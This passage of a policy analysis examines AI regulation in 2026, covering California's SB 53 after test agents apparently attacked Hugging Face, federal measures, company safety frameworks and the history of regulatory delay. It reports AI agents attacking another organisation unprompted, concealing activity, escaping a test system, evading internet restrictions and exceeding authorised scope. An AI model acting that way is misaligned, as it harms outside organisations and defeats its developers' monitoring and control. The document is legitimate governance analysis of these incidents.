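If the attack on Hugging Face had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after identifying its agents. At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local's account of the hearing does not establish whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

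The law covers unreleased models. Its text, as published by Counsel Stack, requires each report to state whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. The obstacle to mandatory reporting was the definition of a critical safety incident, which *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines in detail.

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, meaning at least bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the July attack. The fourth requires no injury, but a model must have deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

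OpenAI had published so little by July that it was hard to tell whether the agents had deceived the company. METR's August report found that agents had concealed some of their activity, which strengthened the case that they had.

The condition about testing is also open to dispute. KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are less certain, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability in a controlled environment, and apparently not to produce deception or an attack on another company. Their reading fits the wording better, since the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself.

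The condition about catastrophe is the hardest to meet. The attack caused limited financial harm, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It did show that AI agents could attack a company without instructions, which increases the possible damage, but many other improvements in capability would do the same.

Arnold and Llerena object that these conditions are circular. A company may not owe a report until it establishes that its model was deceptive and that the risk of catastrophe has risen, but the state needs the report to investigate those questions. The objection is strong, and it also explains why a law passed before the attack did so little when the attack came. The rule, in Bennett Moses's terms, covered too little.

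The Office of Emergency Services replied that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Some filter is necessary. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*), far too many for a small state office to study. But the office could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. This would exclude most trivial cases without requiring anyone to prove deception.

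OpenAI itself asked for a similar change in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

Even a compulsory report would have given the state little information, because SB 53 requires not much more than a date and a short summary. OpenAI voluntarily published more than that. The gap in the law matters more when a company prefers not to disclose anything.

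Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report certain safety incidents, including a model acting without a user's request. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made a similar argument against reporting. The bill's annual audits would have made a clearer difference. They would have begun in January 2026, two years before those in Illinois, which fits a former OpenAI employee's estimate that the veto delayed state policy by about two years. It is impossible to know whether an auditor would have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment before July.

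California has since moved back towards audits. On 9 September, Newsom signed one law creating a framework for independent audits of AI systems and another setting up a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. He also called for national rules.

### Washington's voluntary accord

On 27 September, the New York Times published Satariano and Kang's *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*. According to Parekh's summary, the article drew on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts, and concluded that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between technology and policymaking. A British member of Parliament told the newspaper that governments think in years rather than weeks or months.

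Interviews cannot show that this gap is wider than, for example, the one after 1945. The article's specific cases are better evidence. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bill on safety testing in April, but it had not advanced five months later. Representative Ted Lieu proposed a law on shutting down AI systems after the Hugging Face attack but could not interest enough colleagues. Many other governments were waiting for the United States and China to take the lead.

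President Trump had called the risks of AI a hoax and said that regulation would help China. Two days after the article appeared, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI. The one-page Accord is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its layers of oversight, including internal controls to keep models from gaining unintended access to technical systems, a team to check that those controls work, and an external auditor. The companies also agreed to oversight by their boards.

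Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn them into binding regulation.

The administration soon began to sound stricter. On 4 October, Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Five days later, after Anthropic's disclosures, the task force announced that companies had to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, and that this process was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

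MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reported that Clayton was still considering on 17 October whether to make reporting mandatory. The announcement of 9 October was therefore closer to a public demand than a law. Companies might still comply, since few would want to quarrel openly with the White House, but they could not look up which incidents to report or how many days they had to do so. The task force has until 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation, to make recommendations.

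The Accord's signatories had also not yet hired an external auditor in early December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire one by the end of the month, which would be 93 days after the signing. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

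These steps come in an awkward order. An auditor hired on 31 December may have to wait a month for the minimum standards the company is supposed to meet, and the board committee may then review compliance before the auditor has examined much. Each company also chooses its own auditor. The Accord could still lead to useful checks, but nobody could judge them by December.

### The FTC and existing consumer law

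The FTC could investigate without a new statute because it already enforces consumer protection law. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency reportedly planned to seek testimony from the companies' top executives. The day before the subpoenas, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had separately announced an investigation into the July attack.

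These subpoenas gave the federal government a legal power to demand records, which it had lacked all summer. Members of Congress had asked OpenAI for important records with little success. But consumer law is an indirect way to regulate the testing of AI models. The FTC asked for marketing materials and privacy policies as well as documents about the incidents, which suggests that it may examine whether the companies misled their customers. A company could describe its safety practices honestly and still run unsafe tests. Hugging Face, a victim of the July attack, is itself a business and may never have relied on anything OpenAI told consumers.

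Computer crime law fits the attack more directly, though imperfectly. An AI policy specialist told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which generally punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI told its models to practise hacking in a closed environment but says nobody told them to attack another company, so it is unclear whose intention a prosecutor could prove. Clayton believes developers are responsible when their products break into other people's websites, but a court would still have to find a law that makes them responsible.

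### Congress and the power to override the states

Trahan and Obernolte's bill, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could also suspend a developer's work, including its internal use of a model, if that work presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover unreleased models, but it might not have stopped the July agents, since officials could not have ordered a suspension before they knew about the danger.

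Much of the dispute over the bill is about pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. The original text would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

Attempts to override state AI laws had already been under way for more than a year. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws where the two conflicted. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase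 State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to pre-empt state laws.

Technology companies want a single national standard. Their trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that federal pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. More than nine-tenths of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The group has a stronger, practical complaint that some state online safety laws require companies to verify ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

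Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, has the opposite worry, that pre-emption would stop states from responding to new risks. Keith quotes him objecting to a provision that would bind the states for three years: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The growth in METR's time horizons since 2023 supports his point. If the original clause had been in force in July, California might have been unable to close the gap in SB 53 that the Hugging Face attack had just revealed.

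On 19 November, Trahan outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws. This is more flexible, but someone would have to decide which laws are weaker. Suppose a federal law required reports within three days but only after physical harm, while a state law required them within 15 days of any unauthorised access. The federal deadline would be shorter, but the state law would cover more incidents, so either could be considered more protective. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not accepted her changes and that she might go ahead without him.

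From January 2027 the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but they would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override the veto. A cross-party House caucus on AI safety formed in November and plans to help Congress respond quickly to incidents, but it cannot give itself the power to demand reports from companies.

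### Did the law fail?

Wiener thinks the events of 2026 proved wrong the critics who had called his concerns hypothetical in 2024. Less than two years later, agents under test attacked another company. There had also been closer warnings. In April 2026, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to leave an isolated test system, and it did so, then went further than he had asked. On this reading, legislators had a description of the danger and a bill before them, and chose to wait.

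The opposite reading is that existing arrangements worked fairly well. Hugging Face stopped the attack without help from a regulator. OpenAI identified its agents, contacted law enforcement and later paused some of its training. Nobody died, and agencies investigated under laws already in place. Newsom's office defended SB 53 as a law designed to be updated as threats change. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who were among the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they had no regrets, and Khanna wants federal regulation instead.

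This reading fits the first ten days of the Hugging Face case, but fits the Medicare and visa cases much less well. Hugging Face is a technology company that could detect an AI agent in its systems. Smaller organisations may not be able to, and would then depend on the developer to notice and tell them. KQED also points out that other developers' silence does not show that they had no incidents. The known incidents may be the ones that companies handled best, or the ones they chose to disclose.

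SB 53's failure to inform officials is a stronger argument against it than its failure to prevent the attack. The law mainly requires companies to disclose information, so even a perfectly drafted reporting duty would have started only after the agents had reached Hugging Face. To prevent the attack, California would have needed enforceable standards for test environments, or auditors who knew what to look for. But a reporting duty could have helped the next potential victim if officials had learned in May what OpenAI was seeing.

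That gap will remain after New York's law takes effect in January. Arnold and Llerena note that California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident the same way. If agents repeat the July attack in 2027 and nobody is hurt, their developer could argue in all three states that it has nothing to report.

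## Safety commitments that AI companies made in advance

In 2023, before any law required it, the leading AI companies began publishing safety frameworks of the kind SB 53 now requires. The companies promised precautions against capabilities that their models did not yet have, so the frameworks were an early attempt to govern a technology before it existed. By autumn 2026, at least one model had reached the highest level of danger in its developer's framework, so anyone could compare what the company had promised with what it did.

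### The parts of an if-then commitment

An if-then commitment is a company's promise to adopt a specified safeguard if a model reaches a specified capability. The company also chooses a test for the capability and explains what it will do if the safeguard isn't ready, which is usually to pause.

Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, gives an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). It applies to a model whose coaching would give a person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer may release such a model only if even determined users reliably fail to get this coaching from it. The developer must also store the model where terrorists are very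 unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot store the model this securely should not release it, or even keep it.

Testing for the capability is difficult. The most informative experiment would be to have novices try to make the weapon, which is unacceptable. Researchers can substitute a germ that does not spread between people, but such trials are slow and expensive, so most testers in 2024 used simpler tasks, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails easy questions probably cannot guide a terrorist through making the weapon, but one that answers them correctly may or may not be able to. These simpler tests therefore become less informative as models approach the threshold.

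The arrangement is attractive because nobody has to predict when the capability will arrive. People who expect it next year and people who think it will never arrive can accept the same promise, because the second group expects the promise to require little more than testing. This avoids part of Collingridge's information problem, although somebody still has to guess which capabilities will be dangerous.

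### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and put Anthropic's own models at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic compared defining the higher levels to "building the airplane while flying it", because they were for systems nobody had built, whereas biosafety levels cover germs that already exist.

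Anthropic pledged in its scaling policy to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models outran its ability to make them safe. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the pledge perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

Anthropic also said that if its competitors' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed itself to loosen its commitments substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI development threatening imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

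To avoid crossing a threshold by accident, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method. The tests were meant to give a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level. Call the dangerous level D, and suppose a model passes a test just below D/6. The next test comes at

4 × D/6 = 2D/3,

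so training would stop a third short of the danger. The calculation works only if Anthropic knows roughly where D is. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing could not support so precise a figure. It also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six.

Despite these changes, the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the pledge, a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That month, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. But it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters,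 rather than from an employee stealing a model.

### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

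Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress, in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait for a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. It makes no promise to wait if a careless rival is close behind, which is when waiting would hurt it most.

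In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Anthropic must disclose in the report when a model poses a significant risk, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. Outside experts must review any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. These duties require Anthropic to publish more than the 2023 policy did, but they do not require it to hold back a model.

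Anthropic (2026) explained the change the same day, saying that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the uncertain results persuaded hardly anyone, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

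Some of the safeguards that later models might need were also more than any single company could provide. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, an American research institute, found that protecting a model against the most capable foreign intelligence services was "currently not possible".

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer pauses and the others do not, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Suppose two companies each run a 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 4%. If one pauses and the other's risk stays the same, the total falls to 2%. The total rises only if the pause more than doubles the other company's risk. That might happen if the cautious company's safety research was protecting both of them, but a rival that was already racing might hardly change its behaviour. Anthropic did not estimate how much a pause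 would change rivals' risk, and it acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI published its own framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023 and rewrote it as the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Both versions have a "Critical" level for the most dangerous capabilities. In cybersecurity, this level depends partly on zero-day exploits, which are attacks that use a flaw the software's maker does not know about. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this level. The table compares the rules in both versions with what the company did.

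| | December 2023 | April 2025 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical cyber capability | Zero-day exploits "across all software projects", or new kinds of attack planned and carried out from only a general goal | Zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or the same kinds of attack | OpenAI concludes that Astra qualifies |
| Further development | Only if the risk is "high" or lower after safeguards | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | OpenAI pauses work that does not meet new controls and continues the rest |
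| Release | Only if the risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | OpenAI releases Astra but restricts its advanced cyber capabilities |

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made one trigger easier to reach, since hardly any model could meet the old requirement of breaking into all software. But it did not specify the safeguard required once the trigger was reached. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

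On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security controls.

Astra then got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In other tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

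OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later, 27 days after first raising the possibility of that designation.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the wording. The company acted while the result was still uncertain, earlier than the text strictly required. But it did not halt all development of Astra, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the designation. Under the 2025 wording, a halt ends when OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, so the company decides when it has done enough.

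The release involved a similar judgement. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its restrictions on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

Attempts are not really independent, and OpenAI has other filters and monitoring behind the refusals, which should lower the figure. The 2023 version would have required these layers to bring the risk down to "medium", meaning that the model speeds up human attackers but does not replace them. They may have done so. The 2025 version required only that the remaining risk be small enough, and OpenAI itself judged whether it was.

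### Whether promises or incidents caused the pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, which counts against the view that their commitments were empty. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results on tasks) for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest run for longer. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

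OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the attack on Hugging Face and the evidence that Astra might be Critical. *Path to Astra* links the two-week pause to the attack. The restrictions of 7 August came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI stressed that Astra had played no part in the attack, so the framework probably had some effect independent of the attack. But OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", which means its written rules had not been enough.

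Anthropic paused after its models had broken into other organisations' systems. These incidents seem to explain the pause better than the company's policy does, since it had weakened its pledge in February and nothing in version 3.0 of the policy clearly required a pause.

OpenAI paused again in late September, this time stopping most training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. News reports connected the pause to earlier incidents. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites.

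The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for advance commitments. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A failed test stopped the release before customers had the model, which is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work. But OpenAI was already under investigation and had just paused its training, so it had other reasons to be careful.

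The two-week pause in August has ended and the largest run has restarted, although OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. OpenAI said it would end the September pause once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It is unclear whether OpenAI has ended that pause, or whether Anthropic has restarted all its training environments.

### Weakening or learning

A company gives up almost nothing when it makes a promise about a future model, just as embryo researchers gave up almost nothing under the 14-day rule in 1990. The sacrifices come once the model exists. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards may mistakenly block legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A company that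 pauses also loses sales to rivals that do not. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that nobody should expect "voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities".

He nevertheless defends version 3.0 in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He is right that the policy was always revocable. But the exception in the 2023 text was for an extreme emergency, and ordinary competition between companies is a much weaker reason.

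Companies may also revise their policies because they have learned something. Nobody had written such a policy before 2023, so the first attempt was unlikely to be correct. A revision should be judged by whether the company made it because it had learned something about the danger or because the promise had become burdensome to keep. Most of the 2024 changes seem to reflect learning. Anthropic found, for example, that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests. In the same revision, it stopped treating early signs of self-copying as an automatic reason for ASL-3 safeguards, because it had concluded that those abilities did not require them.

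The change of February 2026 is different because Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge mainly in response to what competitors and governments were doing. It did not claim that the models had turned out to be less dangerous. Anthropic had also learned that its thresholds were hard to apply, but that is a reason for better tests or a wider margin of safety. The argument that promises weaken as the capability they cover gets closer is therefore strong in this case. Anthropic did at least change the policy openly, before it had to break it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of 8 July was the fourth new version in under five months.

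### What a law could fix

A law could bind every developer in a country, which would remove much of Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. It could also require a company to give notice before weakening a promise, and punish it for breaking one. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers had to argue that their systems were safe, and whether those arguments were good enough.

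Existing laws adopt only part of these commitments. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, notes in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. California adopted the idea of a published framework but not the original promise to pause. Companies can also set out their legal duties and voluntary commitments in separate documents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations in California and the EU, while its promise to halt development is in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. A company may therefore be able to weaken its voluntary promise without changing the document it shows to regulators.

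A legislature, however, cannot make an ambiguous test clear or supply a safeguard that nobody has invented. A law that required protection against the best foreign spies would therefore amount to a ban until someone found a way to provide that protection. Developers in other countries might also ignore the law.

A binding promise also protects people only from dangers its writers foresaw. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents were in an internal test. For models at the High cyber level, one step below Critical, the 2025 framework required protection against misaligned behaviour in "large-scale internal deployment". Even if that requirement had been law in July, OpenAI could have argued that a test was not a deployment.

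## Why the delays happened: the cases compared

In most cases, somebody had warned governments and knew roughly what to do, but other obstacles delayed action. Niels Bohr asked for international control of the bomb before anyone had tested one, and California's legislature passed a bill on dangerous AI models almost two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The dates in the table are judgements, because people disagreed at the time about when a rule was needed.

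| Case | When a response was needed | When it came | What mainly held it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious toleration in England | By the 1550s | 1689, for most Protestants | Rulers and the established church benefited from religious uniformity |
| Injured workers in the United States | By about 1870 | About 1915 | Employers and unions each expected to do better under other rules |
| Nuclear weapons | July 1945 | March 1970, and only in part | The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections |
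| Gene splicing | 1973 | 1974 (voluntary pause) and 1976 (NIH guidelines) | Very little, though scientists needed time to estimate the risks |
| Growing embryos past 14 days | May 2016 | August 1991 | Nothing, since the rule came almost 25 years early |
| Social media | Disputed, some time after 2004 | 2018 to 2025 | Companies benefited from the law of 1996, and researchers disagreed about the harm |
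| General-purpose AI in the EU | By November 2022 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Mostly procedure |
| AI agents in the United States | Before July 2026 | No federal law by December 2026 | Legislators disagreed about whether the danger was real, and later about the powers of the states |
| AI companies' own commitments | Before models became dangerous | From 2023 | Little at first, but competition later weakened Anthropic's pledge |

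### Five causes of delay

Some effects were unforeseeable, but ignorance delayed the response less than one might expect. In three of the cases, it led to a badly fitting rule rather than no rule. The scientists who paused gene splicing did so because they did not know how dangerous it was. Congress legislated in 1996, when hardly anyone there could have predicted platforms that choose posts for billions of people. California also passed SB 53 without knowing what was coming.

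Some of the longest delays happened because people who gained from the old rules resisted changing them. American states adopted workers' compensation only after costly lawsuits had changed employers' minds. Section 230 had even stronger defenders in the companies it had helped enrich. This kind of delay ends when the beneficiaries change their minds or lose power, and more evidence of harm may do little to cause either.

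Rivals may also all want a rule but each refuse to go first. This reluctance delayed a nuclear treaty for decades, while Congress passed its own law in about a year. Competition was also one reason three EU governments resisted binding duties on foundation models, and a main reason Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

Procedure matters most for the EU AI Act, where most of the wait for enforcement came after the political deal. Some procedural delay is useful. A public hearing, for example, lets people object before a mistake becomes binding.

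In other cases, people could not agree that there was any harm to prevent. Research might eventually settle how much social media damages teenagers' mental health, but Parliament spent six years on the moral status of an embryo, which no study could have settled. In 2024, members of Congress called the dangers that California's SB 1047 addressed "hypothetical". No such attack had happened, but a danger can be likely before it has ever occurred. The dispute was about how much evidence a legislature needs before it acts.

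One cause of delay can look like another. A company that profits from an old rule has a reason to dispute the evidence of harm, so a financial interest can look like scientific doubt. Opponents of a bill can also use procedure to block it. The 1985 bill to ban embryo research ran out of time because its opponents deliberately used it up, so the real cause was a moral disagreement.

### How long lawmaking normally takes

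Ordinary workplace safety rules show how much delay is normal. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers the 58 significant standards that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took an average of 93 months, or nearly eight years, to issue each one. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest about 19 years.

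Congress or the courts had set a timetable for nine of the 58, and these took about 55 months on average. The other 49 must therefore have averaged

(58 × 93 − 9 × 55) / 49 ≈ 100 months.

The timetables probably helped, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because Congress also exempted at least three of the nine rules from some of the usual steps and may have chosen rules that were easier to write.

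Officials and experts told GAO that OSHA was slow because of growing procedural requirements, strict court review and changing priorities. When OSHA concentrated on one standard, work on several others stalled. OSHA could issue emergency standards, but at the time of GAO's report it had not done so since 1983 because it found the necessary evidence too difficult to compile.

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) covered a wider range of subjects, including medicines, air pollution and financial markets. The 16 rules it studied, from four agencies, took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. GAO chose the rules at random within those agencies but warned that they did not represent all federal rules.

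The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* counts 415 laws completed between July 2019 and July 2024. One of them, the AI Act, took almost 38 months from proposal to signature, nearly twice the average.

| Rules | Start of the count | Average time until final |
|---|---|---|
| 58 OSHA standards, 1981 to 2010 | OSHA first announces the work | 93 months |
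| The same 58 standards | OSHA publishes a proposal | 39 months |
| 16 American federal rules, 2006 to 2008 | The agency begins work | About 48 months |
| 415 EU laws, 2019 to 2024 | The Commission publishes a proposal | 20 months |

The EU looks only about twice as fast as OSHA when both counts start at the proposal, although comparing 20 months with 93 makes it look more than four times as fast. The American figures also leave out the time Congress took to pass the laws that let agencies write these rules.

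The evidence is mixed on whether lawmaking is also getting slower, as writers on the pacing problem claim. OSHA's average time to issue a standard rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s. Safety+Health's *Public Citizen* reports that the campaign group Public Citizen found that American rules with large economic effects took 2.4 years on average, but those completed in 2016 took 3.8.

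The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) reports that EU laws agreed at first reading, the earliest stage, took an average of 17 months in 2019–2024, down from 18 in 2014–2019. This small improvement came from emergencies. During Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, the European Parliament used its urgent procedure for 61 laws, which took 1.7 months on average. Without these laws, the 2019–2024 average was 20 months.

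The time the EU takes to pass a law varies widely, and this variation is more informative than the average. In 2023, the EU passed a law to speed up ammunition production in less than three months. A law on the number of women on company boards was blocked in the Council for ten years. Both went through the same basic legislative procedure. The formal steps therefore seem to need only weeks or months, and most of the remaining time goes on resolving disagreements, working through complicated subjects or waiting for lawmakers' attention.

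Britain also moved quickly in creating its AI Security Institute, which needed no new law because it was part of a government department. The government announced a taskforce on AI models in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and made it a permanent institute that November. The institute tests frontier models, but companies give it access voluntarily and it cannot stop them from releasing a model. Parliament can also make binding rules quickly, as it did with cloned embryos in 2001. That ban was narrow and, like most of the EU's urgent laws, had broad support. A general law on frontier AI would have neither advantage.

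### Why politics cannot speed up at will

In an influential theory of why politics falls behind, the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa distinguishes three kinds of acceleration: technology makes transport, communication and production faster; jobs, families and institutions change within a generation instead of between generations; and people fit more activities into each day. In the interview *Acceleration and resonance*, Rosa argues that institutions and material conditions now change too fast for people to analyse, understand and plan. He calls the result "desynchronisation", meaning that parts of society that must work together move at different speeds.

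Deliberation has trouble keeping up with technology because people cannot listen much faster than they already do. If each of 700 members of the European Parliament spoke for five minutes on a bill, the debate would take about 58 hours. Instant machine translation would not shorten it. Members also have to consult voters, bargain with one another and sometimes change their minds. Rosa thinks this takes longer as societies become more diverse, because people share fewer assumptions. A parliament can save time by leaving most of the work to a committee, but then fewer members take part.

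The American political theorist William Scheuerman is more concerned with who gains power when change speeds up. *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002) starts from John Dewey's 1935 remark that industrial habits had changed fastest, politics had followed at a distance and law had lagged even further. Constitution writers try to write rules for a long and indefinite future, so faster change makes their text outdated sooner. Scheuerman worries that governments will then adapt the constitution with little public participation.

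In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), Scheuerman applies the argument to the separation of powers. Constitutions assign quick action to the executive and deliberation to legislatures and courts, so people look to the executive when a problem seems urgent. A 2005 review with the same title remarked that many political scientists had been slow to take up the subject of acceleration, although thinkers in other disciplines had worried about its political effects since at least the Industrial Revolution.

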